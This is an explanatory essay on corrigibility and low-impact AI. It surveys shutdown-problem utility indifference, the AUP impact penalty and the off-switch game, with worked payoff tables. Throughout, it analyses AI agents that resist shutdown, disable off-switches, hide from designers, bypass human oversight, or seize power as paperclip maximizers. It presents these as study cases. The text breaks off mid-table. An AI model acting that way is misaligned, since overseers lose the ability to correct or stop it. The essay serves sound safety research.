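# Should low impact be part of the definition of corrigibility?

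## What do corrigibility and low impact each mean?

The designers of an AI system have to give it an objective, such as a reward to maximize. Writing an objective that covers everything they care about is hard, and it gets harder as the system becomes more capable. AI safety researchers have therefore spent a good deal of effort on the pessimistic case in which a capable system pursues the wrong objective.

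A corrigible AI system, in the narrow sense of the word, accepts correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it, without resisting or manipulating them. A low-impact system carries out its task without changing the world in large or irreversible ways. The standard method for getting low impact is impact regularization, which adds a penalty to the agent's objective for how much it changes the world compared with a baseline, usually what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

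The factory robot in *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) shows why someone might want both corrigibility and low impact. Its designers make a mistake in its reward function, so it breaks expensive equipment. They notice and want to fix the reward. One risk is that the robot stops them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, explain why an agent that maximizes a utility function U would do this by default: a future in which it no longer maximizes U is usually worse as measured by U. Even an agent that learns its programmers meant some other function U\* has an incentive to keep them from installing it, because it rates the change using U.

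In the other failure, the robot accepts the fix at once, but it has already destroyed the equipment. Turner and colleagues write that if the damage makes it impossible to do well by the right reward function, "then correction is futile". They describe reward design as a game with repeated rounds, in which the designers supply a reward function, the agent optimizes it, and the designers revise it. In those terms, corrigibility ensures there is a next round, and low impact limits how much damage the agent can do in the current one.

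### Corrigibility: four criteria and five desiderata

Soares and Fallenstein wrote their paper with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, and with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford. It is the usual starting point for definitions of corrigibility. An agent is corrigible, on their informal account, if it meets at least four criteria:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
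2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive the programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least to tell the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems. Any new agents that it builds must be corrigible too.

The formal part of the paper takes up a small piece of this, the shutdown problem. The model has three steps. The agent takes an action, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone (and the agent observes which), and the agent takes a second action. The programmers have written a utility function U_N, a first attempt at stating their goals, which may contain errors. They also have a function U_S that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two into one function U that satisfies five desiderata:

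1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes U_N.

Suppose the agent earns U_N when nobody presses the shutdown button and a fixed utility for shutting down when somebody does. Soares and colleagues prove that if the fixed utility is too low, the agent will sacrifice something to make a press less likely. If it is too high, the agent will sacrifice something to make a press more likely, and one way to do that is to alarm people. Their best candidate, utility indifference, adjusts the fixed utility so that the agent expects the same utility either way. That agent shuts down when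 somebody presses the button, but it will not make even the slightest sacrifice to ensure that the machines it builds can be shut down too. It also has odd incentives to arrange for a press whenever it gets bad news. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was still open.

Neither list limits the size of what the agent does. The criteria and the first four desiderata concern the agent's relation to its programmers and their button. An agent that flattens a forest in pursuit of U_N violates none of them, as long as it deceives nobody and the programmers can still stop it. The fifth desideratum even works against restraint, since it requires the agent to maximize a function that the authors call "potentially flawed, and therefore untrusted". The authors also prove that, before any button press, the indifferent agent acts exactly like a plain U_N-maximizer that believes nobody will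 press. They count this as a success on the fifth desideratum, with some technical reservations.

Some large effects are still off limits. Criterion 4 forbids the agent to kill its programmers or wreck the communications they would need to stop it. Whether an action violates the criterion depends on what it damages, regardless of how much. Cutting one wire behind the shutdown button barely changes the world but is a clear violation. Criterion 4 protects the ability to correct *the agent*, which is different from the ability to undo what the agent has done.

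Soares and colleagues consider side effects at one point in the paper, when they ask what shutting down would involve. If an agent is halfway through putting up a building and drops the controls of its heavy machinery as soon as the signal arrives, it may endanger people nearby. If it first takes down everything it has started, parts of it have to stay active for hours or days. Soares and colleagues assume that U_S handles this, and admit that the assumption is unrealistic. So a full account of corrigibility needs a view about consequences, at least for the minutes or days after the button is pressed, but that view doesn't limit what the agent does beforehand.

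We can't conclude much from the omission, because the authors wrote "at least" before their four criteria and said they were not yet sure what corrigible behavior entails. Their setup also allows a programmer to write an impact penalty into U_N. The resulting agent would be restrained because of U_N and, if someone solved the shutdown problem, corrigible because of the way U combines its parts.

### Impact regularization and the AUP penalty

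An impact-regularized agent maximizes a modified reward of this form:

modified reward = task reward − λ × impact

The impact term measures how far an action's results depart from the baseline, and λ (lambda) is a weight the designer picks. At λ = 0 the agent is an ordinary reward maximizer. As λ grows, the agent becomes more cautious and eventually does nothing.

Low impact is attractive because the designer may not need to know much about what people value. The DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that human values are complicated and that a general heuristic like low impact might be easier to capture. The agent might then not do quite what anyone wanted but still avoid turning everything into paperclips. Her host, Daniel Filan, asked whether side effects can be defined without any reference to what humans want. A butterfly flapping its wings changes all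 sorts of things downstream, so a measure that counted every physical difference would heavily penalize the butterfly for changes that nobody minds.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method of Turner and colleagues, avoids comparing physical states directly. It asks how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which need not include the correct one. For each of them, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and from then on did its best by Rᵢ. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is the sum of the absolute changes:

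Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The size of Q-values is arbitrary, so the penalty needs a yardstick. One option, if the auxiliary rewards are all positive, is the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals when it does nothing:

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The agent then maximizes

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R is the task reward. Loosely, Turner and colleagues suggest, λ expresses how wrong the designer thinks R might be.

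In an invented example with two auxiliary goals, a robot has to take a crate to the far end of a warehouse, and shelves stand in the way. It can drive round the shelves, or drive straight through them and arrive sooner, which earns a higher task reward. The auxiliary goals are storing vases on the shelves and moving pallets through the building. Driving round takes a little time that the robot could have spent on the vases. Driving through destroys the shelves, which is terrible for storing vases but slightly good for moving pallets, because there is more room. The scale is 10 + 10 = 20, and λ is 1.

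| Action | Task reward | Q for vases | Q for pallets | Penalty | Penalty / scale | AUP reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive round | 0.8 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Drive through | 1.0 | 2 | 12 | 8 + 2 = 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Given only the task reward, the robot drives through the shelves. If we treat this as a one-off choice, adding the penalty makes it drive round them once λ exceeds about 0.44. Below that, the time saved outweighs the extra penalty for driving through the shelves. Above λ = 16, the penalty for even the careful route exceeds its reward, so the robot stays where it is. The calculation doesn't include humans, so the robot doesn't ask for permission and would act the same way in an empty building.

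Preserving the agent's ability to achieve a few arbitrary goals is meant to protect the goal that matters, because the ability to achieve one goal usually goes along with the ability to achieve others. For example, a broken vase is bad for every objective that involves vases. Turner and colleagues tested this in small gridworlds with randomly drawn auxiliary rewards, and found that as few as five were enough for the agent to avoid side effects. This is encouraging, but the gridworlds were far simpler than a real setting such as a factory.

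Measured impact depends on the baseline, which is what the agent compares the present with. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for changes that would have happened anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent can have an incentive to undo what it was rewarded for. For example, an agent might be rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so every further moment with an intact vase counts as impact, and the agent does best to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. AUP therefore uses a stepwise baseline, in which the agent compares acting with not acting from the current state at each step.

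The absolute value in the formula also matters, because it makes AUP penalize increases in the agent's ability to achieve goals as well as decreases. Relative reachability, an earlier impact measure by Krakovna and colleagues, penalizes only decreases in how easily the agent can reach other states. Suppose a robot is about to be shut down. Hiding from its designers *increases* its ability to achieve nearly every goal, compared with being off, so a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage hiding, but AUP would.

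Turner and colleagues checked this in a gridworld called Correction, where the agent can reach its goal only by disabling an off-switch. The full version of AUP left the switch alone, and they concluded that AUP agents are significantly easier to correct. Their other results make the connection between low impact and corrigibility look weaker. They compared six agents with some form of impact penalty. All six avoided wedging a crate into a corner and bumping into a person, but only two left the off-switch alone.

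One version of AUP failed because it looked only one step ahead. If staying switched on is the single auxiliary goal, then with the paper's discount factor of 0.996, the Q-value of disabling the switch now is 250. The Q-value of waiting one step is 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The calculated impact of disabling the switch is therefore only 1, although the difference between staying on and being shut down is 250. The successful agents looked nine steps ahead. An impact penalty can make an agent accept shutdown, but whether it does depends on details that don't affect how the agent treats crates.

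*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents AUP as a method that avoids side effects and encourages "conservative, reversible behavior". It replaces the fixed λ with one that the system adjusts as it runs, using conformal methods, statistical techniques that here give a guarantee on the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

### The "Limited AI" notes

People working on corrigibility noticed early on that low impact might not belong to it. Arbital, an online encyclopedia with a large section on AI alignment, had a page on corrigibility that now sits in the wiki of the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. Among its open problems are three proposals for making an AI system more restrained, and each comes with a remark that it is in the wrong place. The order of the headings, visible in the cached copy under Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment Forum* entry, shows which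 remark belongs to which proposal:

- **Percentalization**: the AI does something in the top 0.1% of all actions. The note calls this a "Limited AI paradigm" that "ought to go there, not under Corrigibility".
- **Conservative strategies**: the AI stays as close as possible to outcomes and strategies that people have already whitelisted. This is "also actually" a Limited AI paradigm.
- **Low impact measure**: the AI, told to paint all cars pink, paints them pink and does not turn Jupiter into a computer to work out how, or dump toxic runoff from the paint into the groundwater. This is "also really" a Limited AI paradigm.

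These remarks may not be Yudkowsky's, because the notes are unsigned and the page lists him, Soares and others as joint editors.

Yudkowsky writes in *Limited AGI* that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that only performs tasks of limited scope may need only limited material and cognitive powers, which could make it safer than one that acts autonomously. His separate list of research problems for such systems, *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016), gives a low-impact example: an AGI that can paint all cars pink without filling its entire future with pink-painted cars.

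The notes are only weak evidence for keeping the two properties apart. They are decisions about where to file material, with no argument given, and nobody actually moved the three proposals off the page. Usage also shifted later, and Yudkowsky himself counts "low impact" alongside "shutdownability" among the principles of corrigibility in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*. Asking what the inventors of the term meant therefore won't settle the matter, because there is support for both answers.

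### Two positions

On the narrow definition, corrigibility includes only deference and accepting modification. Deference means letting the human decide whether the agent proceeds, stops or is changed. The off-switch game, a model in which a robot can act at once, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off, is about deference in this sense. *Simplifying Corrigibility* argues for a narrow concept as a research strategy, which is to cut corrigibility "down to a bare minimum" to make the problem as simple as possible, then try to solve it. The post replies to Max Harms, who wants corrigibility to be the *only* objective of a potentially superintelligent AI and counts low impact among its consequences.

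A broad definition of corrigibility requires the agent to accept correction and also to avoid drastic actions, which have large effects that are hard or impossible to undo. Some people who hold this view make low impact a separate requirement in the definition. Others, including Harms, think an agent with the right attitude to its overseers would show restraint without that requirement.

Paul Christiano, in a post also called *Corrigibility*, contrasts the narrow idea of respecting an off-switch with his own use of the word "in the broadest possible sense". His list includes AI systems that help him correct his mistakes, stay informed, avoid unpleasant surprises, and acquire resources and keep effective control of them. Helping him acquire and control resources could involve a very large impact. His concept includes much more help with oversight than the four criteria of 2015 do, but it is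 not a broad definition in the sense at issue because it sets no limit on effects.

Narrow and broad definitions of corrigibility classify some agents differently. Suppose an agent tasked with securing a town's water supply dams a river while its overseers are asleep, flooding the valley behind the dam. It hid nothing, left its off-switch alone, and would have stopped if anyone had told it to. The agent is corrigible by the narrow definition, although its designers failed to give it a limit on impact. A broad definition makes low impact part of corrigibility, so the agent was never corrigible by that standard.

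## How can an agent defer with no penalty on impact?

An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to keep people away from its off-switch. Soares and colleagues tried to remove that reason by adjusting the utility the agent gets from shutting down. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a robot that is unsure what it should maximize and treats a press of the switch as evidence that it was about to do something bad. Under some assumptions, this uncertainty is enough to keep the robot from disabling the switch, with no penalty on impact.

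### Three moves and one payoff table

The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action, a, which is worth U_a to the human. She knows U_a, but she can't write down the utility function behind it. The robot has only a probability distribution over U_a. It tries to maximize her utility.

The robot moves first and has three options:

- **Act (a).** The robot bypasses the human, for example by disabling its off-switch, and does a.
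- **Wait (w(a)).** The robot tells the human that it would like to do a. She then lets it go ahead or switches it off.
- **Switch off (s).** The robot switches itself off, which is worth 0.

| Robot's move | Human would switch it off | Human would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U_a |
| Act | U_a | U_a |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |

The human's decision makes a difference only in the first row. The robot's incentive to defer, Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

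Δ = E[π(U_a) × U_a] − max{E[U_a], 0}

Here π(U_a) is the probability that the human lets the robot go ahead when the action is worth U_a, and E is an average over the robot's beliefs. If Δ is positive, the robot waits.

Suppose the human is rational, in the narrow sense that she lets the robot go ahead exactly when U_a is not negative. Then, by Theorem 1 of the paper, Δ is never negative. It is positive if the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

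To see why, compare waiting with each alternative. Waiting beats acting in the bad cases, because the human presses the switch and avoids the loss, and it costs nothing in the good cases. Waiting beats switching off in the good cases, because the action goes ahead, and it costs nothing in the bad ones. Δ is the smaller of these two advantages:

Δ = min{Pr(U_a > 0) × E[U_a | U_a > 0], Pr(U_a < 0) × E[−U_a | U_a < 0]}

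Neither term can be negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard theorem in decision theory that free information never has negative expected value. Here, the robot learns for free from the human's decision whether U_a is above or below zero. Even a robot that is 99% sure of its plan can expect to gain a little from this information.

This result depends on the press of the switch carrying information about whether the action is good. If lightning tripped the switch with the same probability whether the action was good or bad, waiting would be worth some fraction of E[U_a], and the agent could always do at least as well by either acting immediately or switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken this case to the utility indifference of Soares and colleagues, where the agent has no positive reason to want a working switch.

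### Multiplying the stakes by 1,000

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human is rational.

| | Expected value | With every payoff × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 | 2,000 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 | 6,000 |
| Δ | 6 − 2 = 4 | 4,000 |

The robot waits in both columns. A rational human considers only whether U_a is positive or negative, so multiplying the payoffs by a positive number changes none of her decisions. Every expected value is scaled by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs et al., 2017) uses the same fact to simplify the game by grouping all possible values of U_a into two branches, one for good actions and one for bad.

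A robot in this game therefore asks before renaming a file for the same reason it asks before flooding a valley. If the human approves the flood, the robot floods the valley. U_a measures how much she wants the outcome, not how much it changes the world, so a drastic action can have the same U_a as a trivial one.

Assigning zero utility to switching off only fixes where the utility scale starts. The robot isn't penalized for moving away from that zero, so it isn't the baseline of an impact measure. In the notation of the AUP formula, λ is zero throughout. The game doesn't settle how to define corrigibility, but its proof of deference needs no limit on impact.

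The stakes can matter if asking takes up the human's time. Suppose it takes 5 units' worth. At the original stakes, waiting is worth 6 − 5 = 1 and acting is worth 2, so the robot acts without asking. At a thousand times the stakes, waiting is worth 5,995 and acting 2,000, so it asks. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, note that Freedman and Gleave had shown free feedback to be necessary for the game's main results. If asking always takes the same amount of time, the robot consults people more on important decisions, which sounds sensible, but this still doesn't limit what it does once they have agreed.

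### Uncertainty is not enough

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' summary of Theorem 1, a cooperative agent has an incentive to defer because it is uncertain about the human's preferences and she is assumed to be good at choosing in line with them. The shorter summary "uncertain robots defer" omits the conditions that the agent is cooperative and that the human chooses well.

Consider a robot that wants paperclips and doesn't care what the human wants. It thinks its plan will gain 10 paperclips with probability 0.6 and lose 10 with probability 0.4, so it is as uncertain as the robot in the first example. But the human knows nothing about paperclips, and she presses the switch half the time whatever the plan would do. Acting is worth 2 paperclips in expectation and waiting for her is worth only 1, so the robot bypasses her.

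The human also has to decide well. Go back to the cooperative robot and suppose that she makes the wrong decision at a fixed rate ε, for good and bad actions alike. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.4 × ε × 10 = 6 − 10ε

Acting is still worth 2. Waiting is worth the same at ε = 0.4, so the robot has no incentive to wait at that point, and above 0.4 it acts without her. Multiplying the payoffs by 1,000 leaves the threshold at 0.4.

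When the possible gain and loss are the same size, the threshold for the human's error rate equals the probability that the action is bad. The robot defers only while the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot's own best guess. If the robot were 95% sure that the action was good, it would stop deferring once the human's error rate reached 5%.

Wängberg and colleagues give the general version, which works for any belief and allows different error rates for good and bad actions. The value of waiting is the expected gain from good actions the human approves, minus the expected loss from bad actions she approves by mistake.

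Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error differently. Their "noisily rational" human mostly goes wrong when little is at stake. She lets the robot go ahead with probability

π(U_a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U_a / β))

where β measures how noisy her decisions are. In the running example with β = 25, she is wrong about 40.1% of the time. Waiting is worth 1.99, slightly less than acting, so the robot acts. Now multiply the payoffs by ten and keep β at 25. Her error rate drops to 1.8%, waiting is worth about 58 and acting 20, and the robot waits. On this model, larger stakes make the human more reliable and deference more secure.

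How reassuring that is depends on whether people judge important actions more accurately. They may pay more attention when the stakes are high, but the consequences of a drastic action can also be harder to foresee. If β grows in proportion to the payoffs, the error rate stays at 40.1% and the robot keeps bypassing her.

For a robot whose belief about U_a is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the paper splits the incentive into two parts:

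Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and π′ is how steeply her chance of approving rises with the value of the action. The first term is what the robot expects to gain from her judgment, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what it would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate a negative Δ with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to show her an off-switch.

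In the paper's simulations, the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches its evidence. Making it more uncertain than that continues to raise Δ but lowers the value, and the drop is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, rebuilt the model so that the uncertainty comes from machine learning. The human first sends the robot a message listing some of her preferences, such as which of two risottos she likes better when they contain different amounts of butter. The robot learns a utility function from the list. It can then go ahead with a new option, leave things as they are, or defer to her. Their main result covers four cases:

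| | Robot is certain of her utility | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Human is rational** | Deferring is never worse than the alternatives | Deferring is always optimal |
| **Human makes errors** | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on the size of the errors and of the uncertainty |

A robot defers to an imperfect human only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not. If sending messages lowers utility, a robot without uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human.

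Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy preferences, comparing four learning methods. One method produced a single best estimate of the utility function with no measure of uncertainty, which they say is equivalent to using a neural network. The robot using this method never deferred. With the other three methods, which kept track of uncertainty, the robot sometimes deferred and made broadly similar decisions. They had already proved that the robot wouldn't defer under the first method, so the simulation mostly confirms their proof. It is still a useful warning, because a designer could leave out uncertainty for convenience and end up with a robot that doesn't defer.

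### When the robot's model is wrong

The calculations so far assume the robot's probabilities are correct. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, but a programming error makes the robot certain that it is worth +10. The robot also believes, correctly, that the human errs 1% of the time. It values acting at 10 and waiting at 9.9, so it bypasses her. The correct values are 2 for acting and 5.9 for waiting, so it should wait. The off-switch is meant to protect against this sort of mistake, but the mistake also removes the robot's reason to respect it.

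*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates this problem with a game. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a person's reward function from her behavior. Carey's robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which. In 10% of cases, the robot's reward function has a sign error that makes the −50 appear as +54. The faulty robot thinks the risky action is better in either case, so nothing the human tells it can change its choice.

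The sign error and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, which lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5. Since the human gets at most 2 in the remaining cases, she loses on average whatever she does. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to follow it.

Hard-coding the robot to obey the command does help. The human orders the safe action and, if the robot starts on the risky one anyway, shuts it down. She gets 1 from the working robot and 0 from the faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But the fix fails again if the robot can avoid the situation in which the command works. Carey tries two repairs:

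- **A large reward for shutting down.** Both the faulty and the working robot shut down, so the human gets nothing.
- **A simple form of utility indifference.** It works if avoiding the button costs the robot slightly. If avoiding the button *gains* it something, perhaps because the button contains useful parts, the robot avoids it.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a more general negative result. No single reward function that an agent simply maximizes can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria in every environment where the agent can shut itself down or tamper with its own reward. The off-switch game avoids this problem partly because the robot has only three moves, none of which is tampering.

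The opposite reaction to human error is to welcome some disobedience. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives an order in each round, learns about the human's preferences from her orders, and decides whether to follow them. They prove that the best robot is blindly obedient if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If she isn't, it gets her more of what she wants by sometimes disobeying her. They write that a self-driving car should hand over control when its owner thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not when a child switches on manual mode by accident.

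In their simulations, the robot becomes less obedient as it learns. Eventually it follows an order only when the order is the best one available, so it does what it would have done without being told.

Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's model could be wrong. If the model is missing a feature that the human cares about, the robot obeys too little. For example, if a delivery robot has no concept of noise, its owner's order to take the longer, quieter street looks like a mistake. Extra features that don't matter make the robot more obedient, so they recommend giving it a more complex model than it seems to need. They also propose a check for missing features. A robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate of the human's preferences should follow nearly every first order, so if it is inclined to disobey one, it is probably missing a feature and should obey more.

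Carey replies that a safeguard against some modeling errors leaves the robot incorrigible with respect to the others. For the off-switch theorems to apply in practice, the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Nobody can compute with uncertainty on that scale, so designers will use approximations, and those can contain bugs. Carey would rather rely on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module.

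*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the disagreement as one over whether this behavior is a feature or a bug. That depends on what the switch is for. If the human uses it to give advice, Milli and colleagues are right that a good assistant sometimes overrides bad advice. If it is a last resort for when the assistant has gone wrong, the assistant's opinion of the advice shouldn't determine whether it defers. Corrigibility in the narrow sense is about the second use, so Carey's objection is more serious here.

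### When the robot knows things the human doesn't

The human in the original game knows exactly how good the action is. Garber and colleagues drop that assumption and find that a robot with the right goal may still bypass the perfectly rational human it is helping.

In their File Deletion Game, a human wants a robot to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The robot has a piece of code that works on one version or the other, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

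| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the robot always asks. The human doesn't know what code it has, so she decides by the average payoff of saying yes. That average is −1 on version 1.0, so she says no, and +2 on version 2.0, so she says yes. The expected payoff of always asking is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

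The pair can do better if the robot runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code. Legacy code is never very harmful, and it is useful on version 1.0, where the human would have blocked it. The human still prevents the crash, so the expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues state that no other pair of strategies does as well.

Giving the human more information can make the robot defer less. In a version with three possible operating systems, the human at first sees only the first digit of the version number, and the robot always waits. When she can see the whole number, the best strategy raises the expected payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the robot waits for only one of its two types of code. Deference can also fall when the robot has less information or can send longer messages. In one construction, the robot always waits until a single message is added to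 its vocabulary, after which it almost never waits.

Always deferring is optimal for a robot if the human knows everything it knows, while a robot that knows everything the human knows never needs to defer. A robot can bring about the first case by telling the human everything it has observed, and can then safely leave the decision to her. That would be hard to arrange with a system that takes in far more data than she could read.

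The human in the File Deletion example is better off on average when the robot bypasses her, so helping someone and deferring to her can require different actions. Scale again doesn't affect the robot's choice. If every number in the table were a thousand times larger, the robot would still run the legacy code without asking in the same circumstances, but it would risk a loss of 1,000 instead of 1.

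### When the robot has nothing left to learn

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their game is limited in an important way, because the robot learns about the objective only from whether the human presses the switch. If it had other sources of information, they write, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. Arbital's article *updated deference* makes this a general objection, called the problem of fully updated deference.

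Suppose an AI system knows that people want one of two goals, each with probability one half. It scores 100 if it pursues the right goal and 0 if it pursues the wrong one. If people shut it down and carry on without it, they score 60 on whichever goal is right.

| Policy | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Guess a goal and pursue it | 50 |
| Split its efforts evenly | 50 |
| Allow shutdown | 60 |
| Prevent shutdown, study people until the answer is clear, then pursue it | 100 |

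If the last row were missing, the system would let people shut it down, even though it could be better than they are at achieving the goal. With that row available, it resists even before it has finished learning, because it can foresee that it will learn the answer and can protect itself until then.

The article considers several ways to make the uncertainty permanent and finds the same difficulty in each. The system defers because it treats people's behavior as a good guide to the right goal. If so, it can learn the goal by watching them. If their behavior carries no information about the goal, the system has no reason to defer. If some uncertainty remains that no observation could resolve, the system averages over the possibilities and treats the average as a fixed goal.

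The simulations by Milli and colleagues contain a mild version of this, but their robot is learning the correct preferences, so the human benefits. The danger is a system whose candidate goals don't include the correct one. It will learn all it can, settle on the best of the wrong goals, and have no reason to let anyone change it.

Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game* and founder of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, replied to the objection in a debate with Yudkowsky, which appeared in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell makes three main points:

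- The system in the objection is completely certain of a terrible goal. That can happen only if its designers gave zero probability to everything better.
- "Keep observing" is itself an action. Unless the system is sure that it is harmless, Theorem 1 applies to it as well, and the system should announce the plan and let people veto it.
- A near miss would be acceptable. If the system ends up with a goal that is 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they would achieve alone.

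Yudkowsky answers that the system can stop exploring before it is certain. It stops when it no longer expects more evidence to be worth collecting, and its remaining uncertainty doesn't protect anyone. He also thinks that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would lead the system to values so far from human ones that maximizing them would destroy everything people care about. If someone did find the right rule, it would produce what he calls an aligned Sovereign, a system that can safely act on its own. That system still wouldn't let its makers shut it down or fix a line of code they had got wrong.

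The blog's author suggests that the two disagree about whether an AI system could form an uncorrectably wrong model of what humans want. That seems right, and Carey's sign error depended on the same point. Russell's second reply is sound as long as the system believes it would learn something about its true objective from a veto. The reply fails if the system expects to get the same information another way, or has ruled out the possibility that worries the people who can switch it off. Neither of the two calculates the size of the miss.

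A system can also be sure of its goal but unsure of the facts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a robot that knows the human's utility function exactly but lacks some crucial information that she has. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) takes this into account by defining a "settled" agent as one that thinks an override would neither teach it anything about its objective nor correct its mistakes in pursuing it. Such an agent has a reason to make human vetoes less likely, whatever its goal is, unless the goal itself depends on the people who hold the veto. Uncertain agents prefer to defer, provided they are well calibrated and the humans are rational. Clark's argument is theoretical, and he says it is contested how common settled agents are in practice.

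The Arbital article briefly mentions limits on impact when it describes what success would look like. Suppose someone could write down a prior from which an AI system would reliably learn what people value. The designers could then tell the young system that the universe is fragile, and that it would do better to spend another month learning before attempting anything large. With no penalty on impact in its objective, the system would hold back because it believed them, until it had learned enough.

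## Can an agent have either property without the other?

Corrigibility and low impact are logically independent if each can occur without the other. To show that they are, we need an example of a corrigible agent that takes drastic actions and an example of a low-impact agent that resists correction. The robots in the off-switch game defer without any limit on their impact, but most of them are trying to give the human what she wants. We might suspect that they defer only because of these good intentions, and that nobody could get an agent with a destructive goal to defer.

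### One agent for each combination

| | Low impact | Drastic |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts correction** | A warehouse robot that drives round the shelves and stops on command | A paperclip maximizer that would abandon a takeover if someone said "please stop" |
| **Resists correction** | A cleaning robot that ignores "stop" | A paperclip maximizer that disables its off-switch |

*Defining corrigible and useful goals*, a post by Rubi Hudson, describes a corrigible paperclip maximizer that would try to seize power. People could stop the attempt partway through, as long as it took some time, and the agent would be perfectly happy with that outcome. If nobody objected, it would continue. The post also mentions a rock with "AI" painted on it, which resists no updates and changes nothing. An agent can therefore easily have both properties if it doesn't need to be useful.

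A cleaning robot mops one office floor every night, with a heavy penalty for changing anything except the dirt. If someone tells it to stop, it finishes the floor anyway, so it isn't corrigible, but it is unlikely to do more than minor damage.

One could object that resisting correction is itself a large impact, because it takes away people's ability to decide what happens. This is more convincing for a system that people have no other way to stop than for a robot mop, where it fails because anyone can pick the mop up and carry it out of the room. Even for the first kind of system, the resistance would count as impact under a penalty on lost human control but not under one on physical changes to the office.

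An agent can also cause a disaster by obeying an order. *Shutdown utility function* describes an AI that shuts down on request but first builds a machine to make sure nothing ever switches it back on. To do this, the machine takes over all the matter in the universe. The AI isn't corrigible by the 2015 criteria, because its successor, the machine, doesn't take orders. If the machine did accept shutdown, the AI would be deferential but still have a drastic impact. The article treats harmless shutdown as a special case of low impact, so a designer who wants only a safe off-switch still has to solve a small part of the impact problem.

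### When being switched off counts as impact

The cleaning robot resists being switched off because its task reward outweighs a small impact penalty. An impact penalty can also cause the resistance, if being switched off counts as a change.

Suppose the robot has two auxiliary goals and could earn 10 on each while running and 0 while off. Ignoring the scaling term, its AUP penalty is the sum of the absolute changes in how much it could earn on each goal. The owner wants to turn the robot off, either by pulling the plug or by ordering it to switch itself off.

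| Baseline | How the owner stops the robot | Penalty if it goes off | Penalty if it stays on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Pulls the plug | 20 | 0 |
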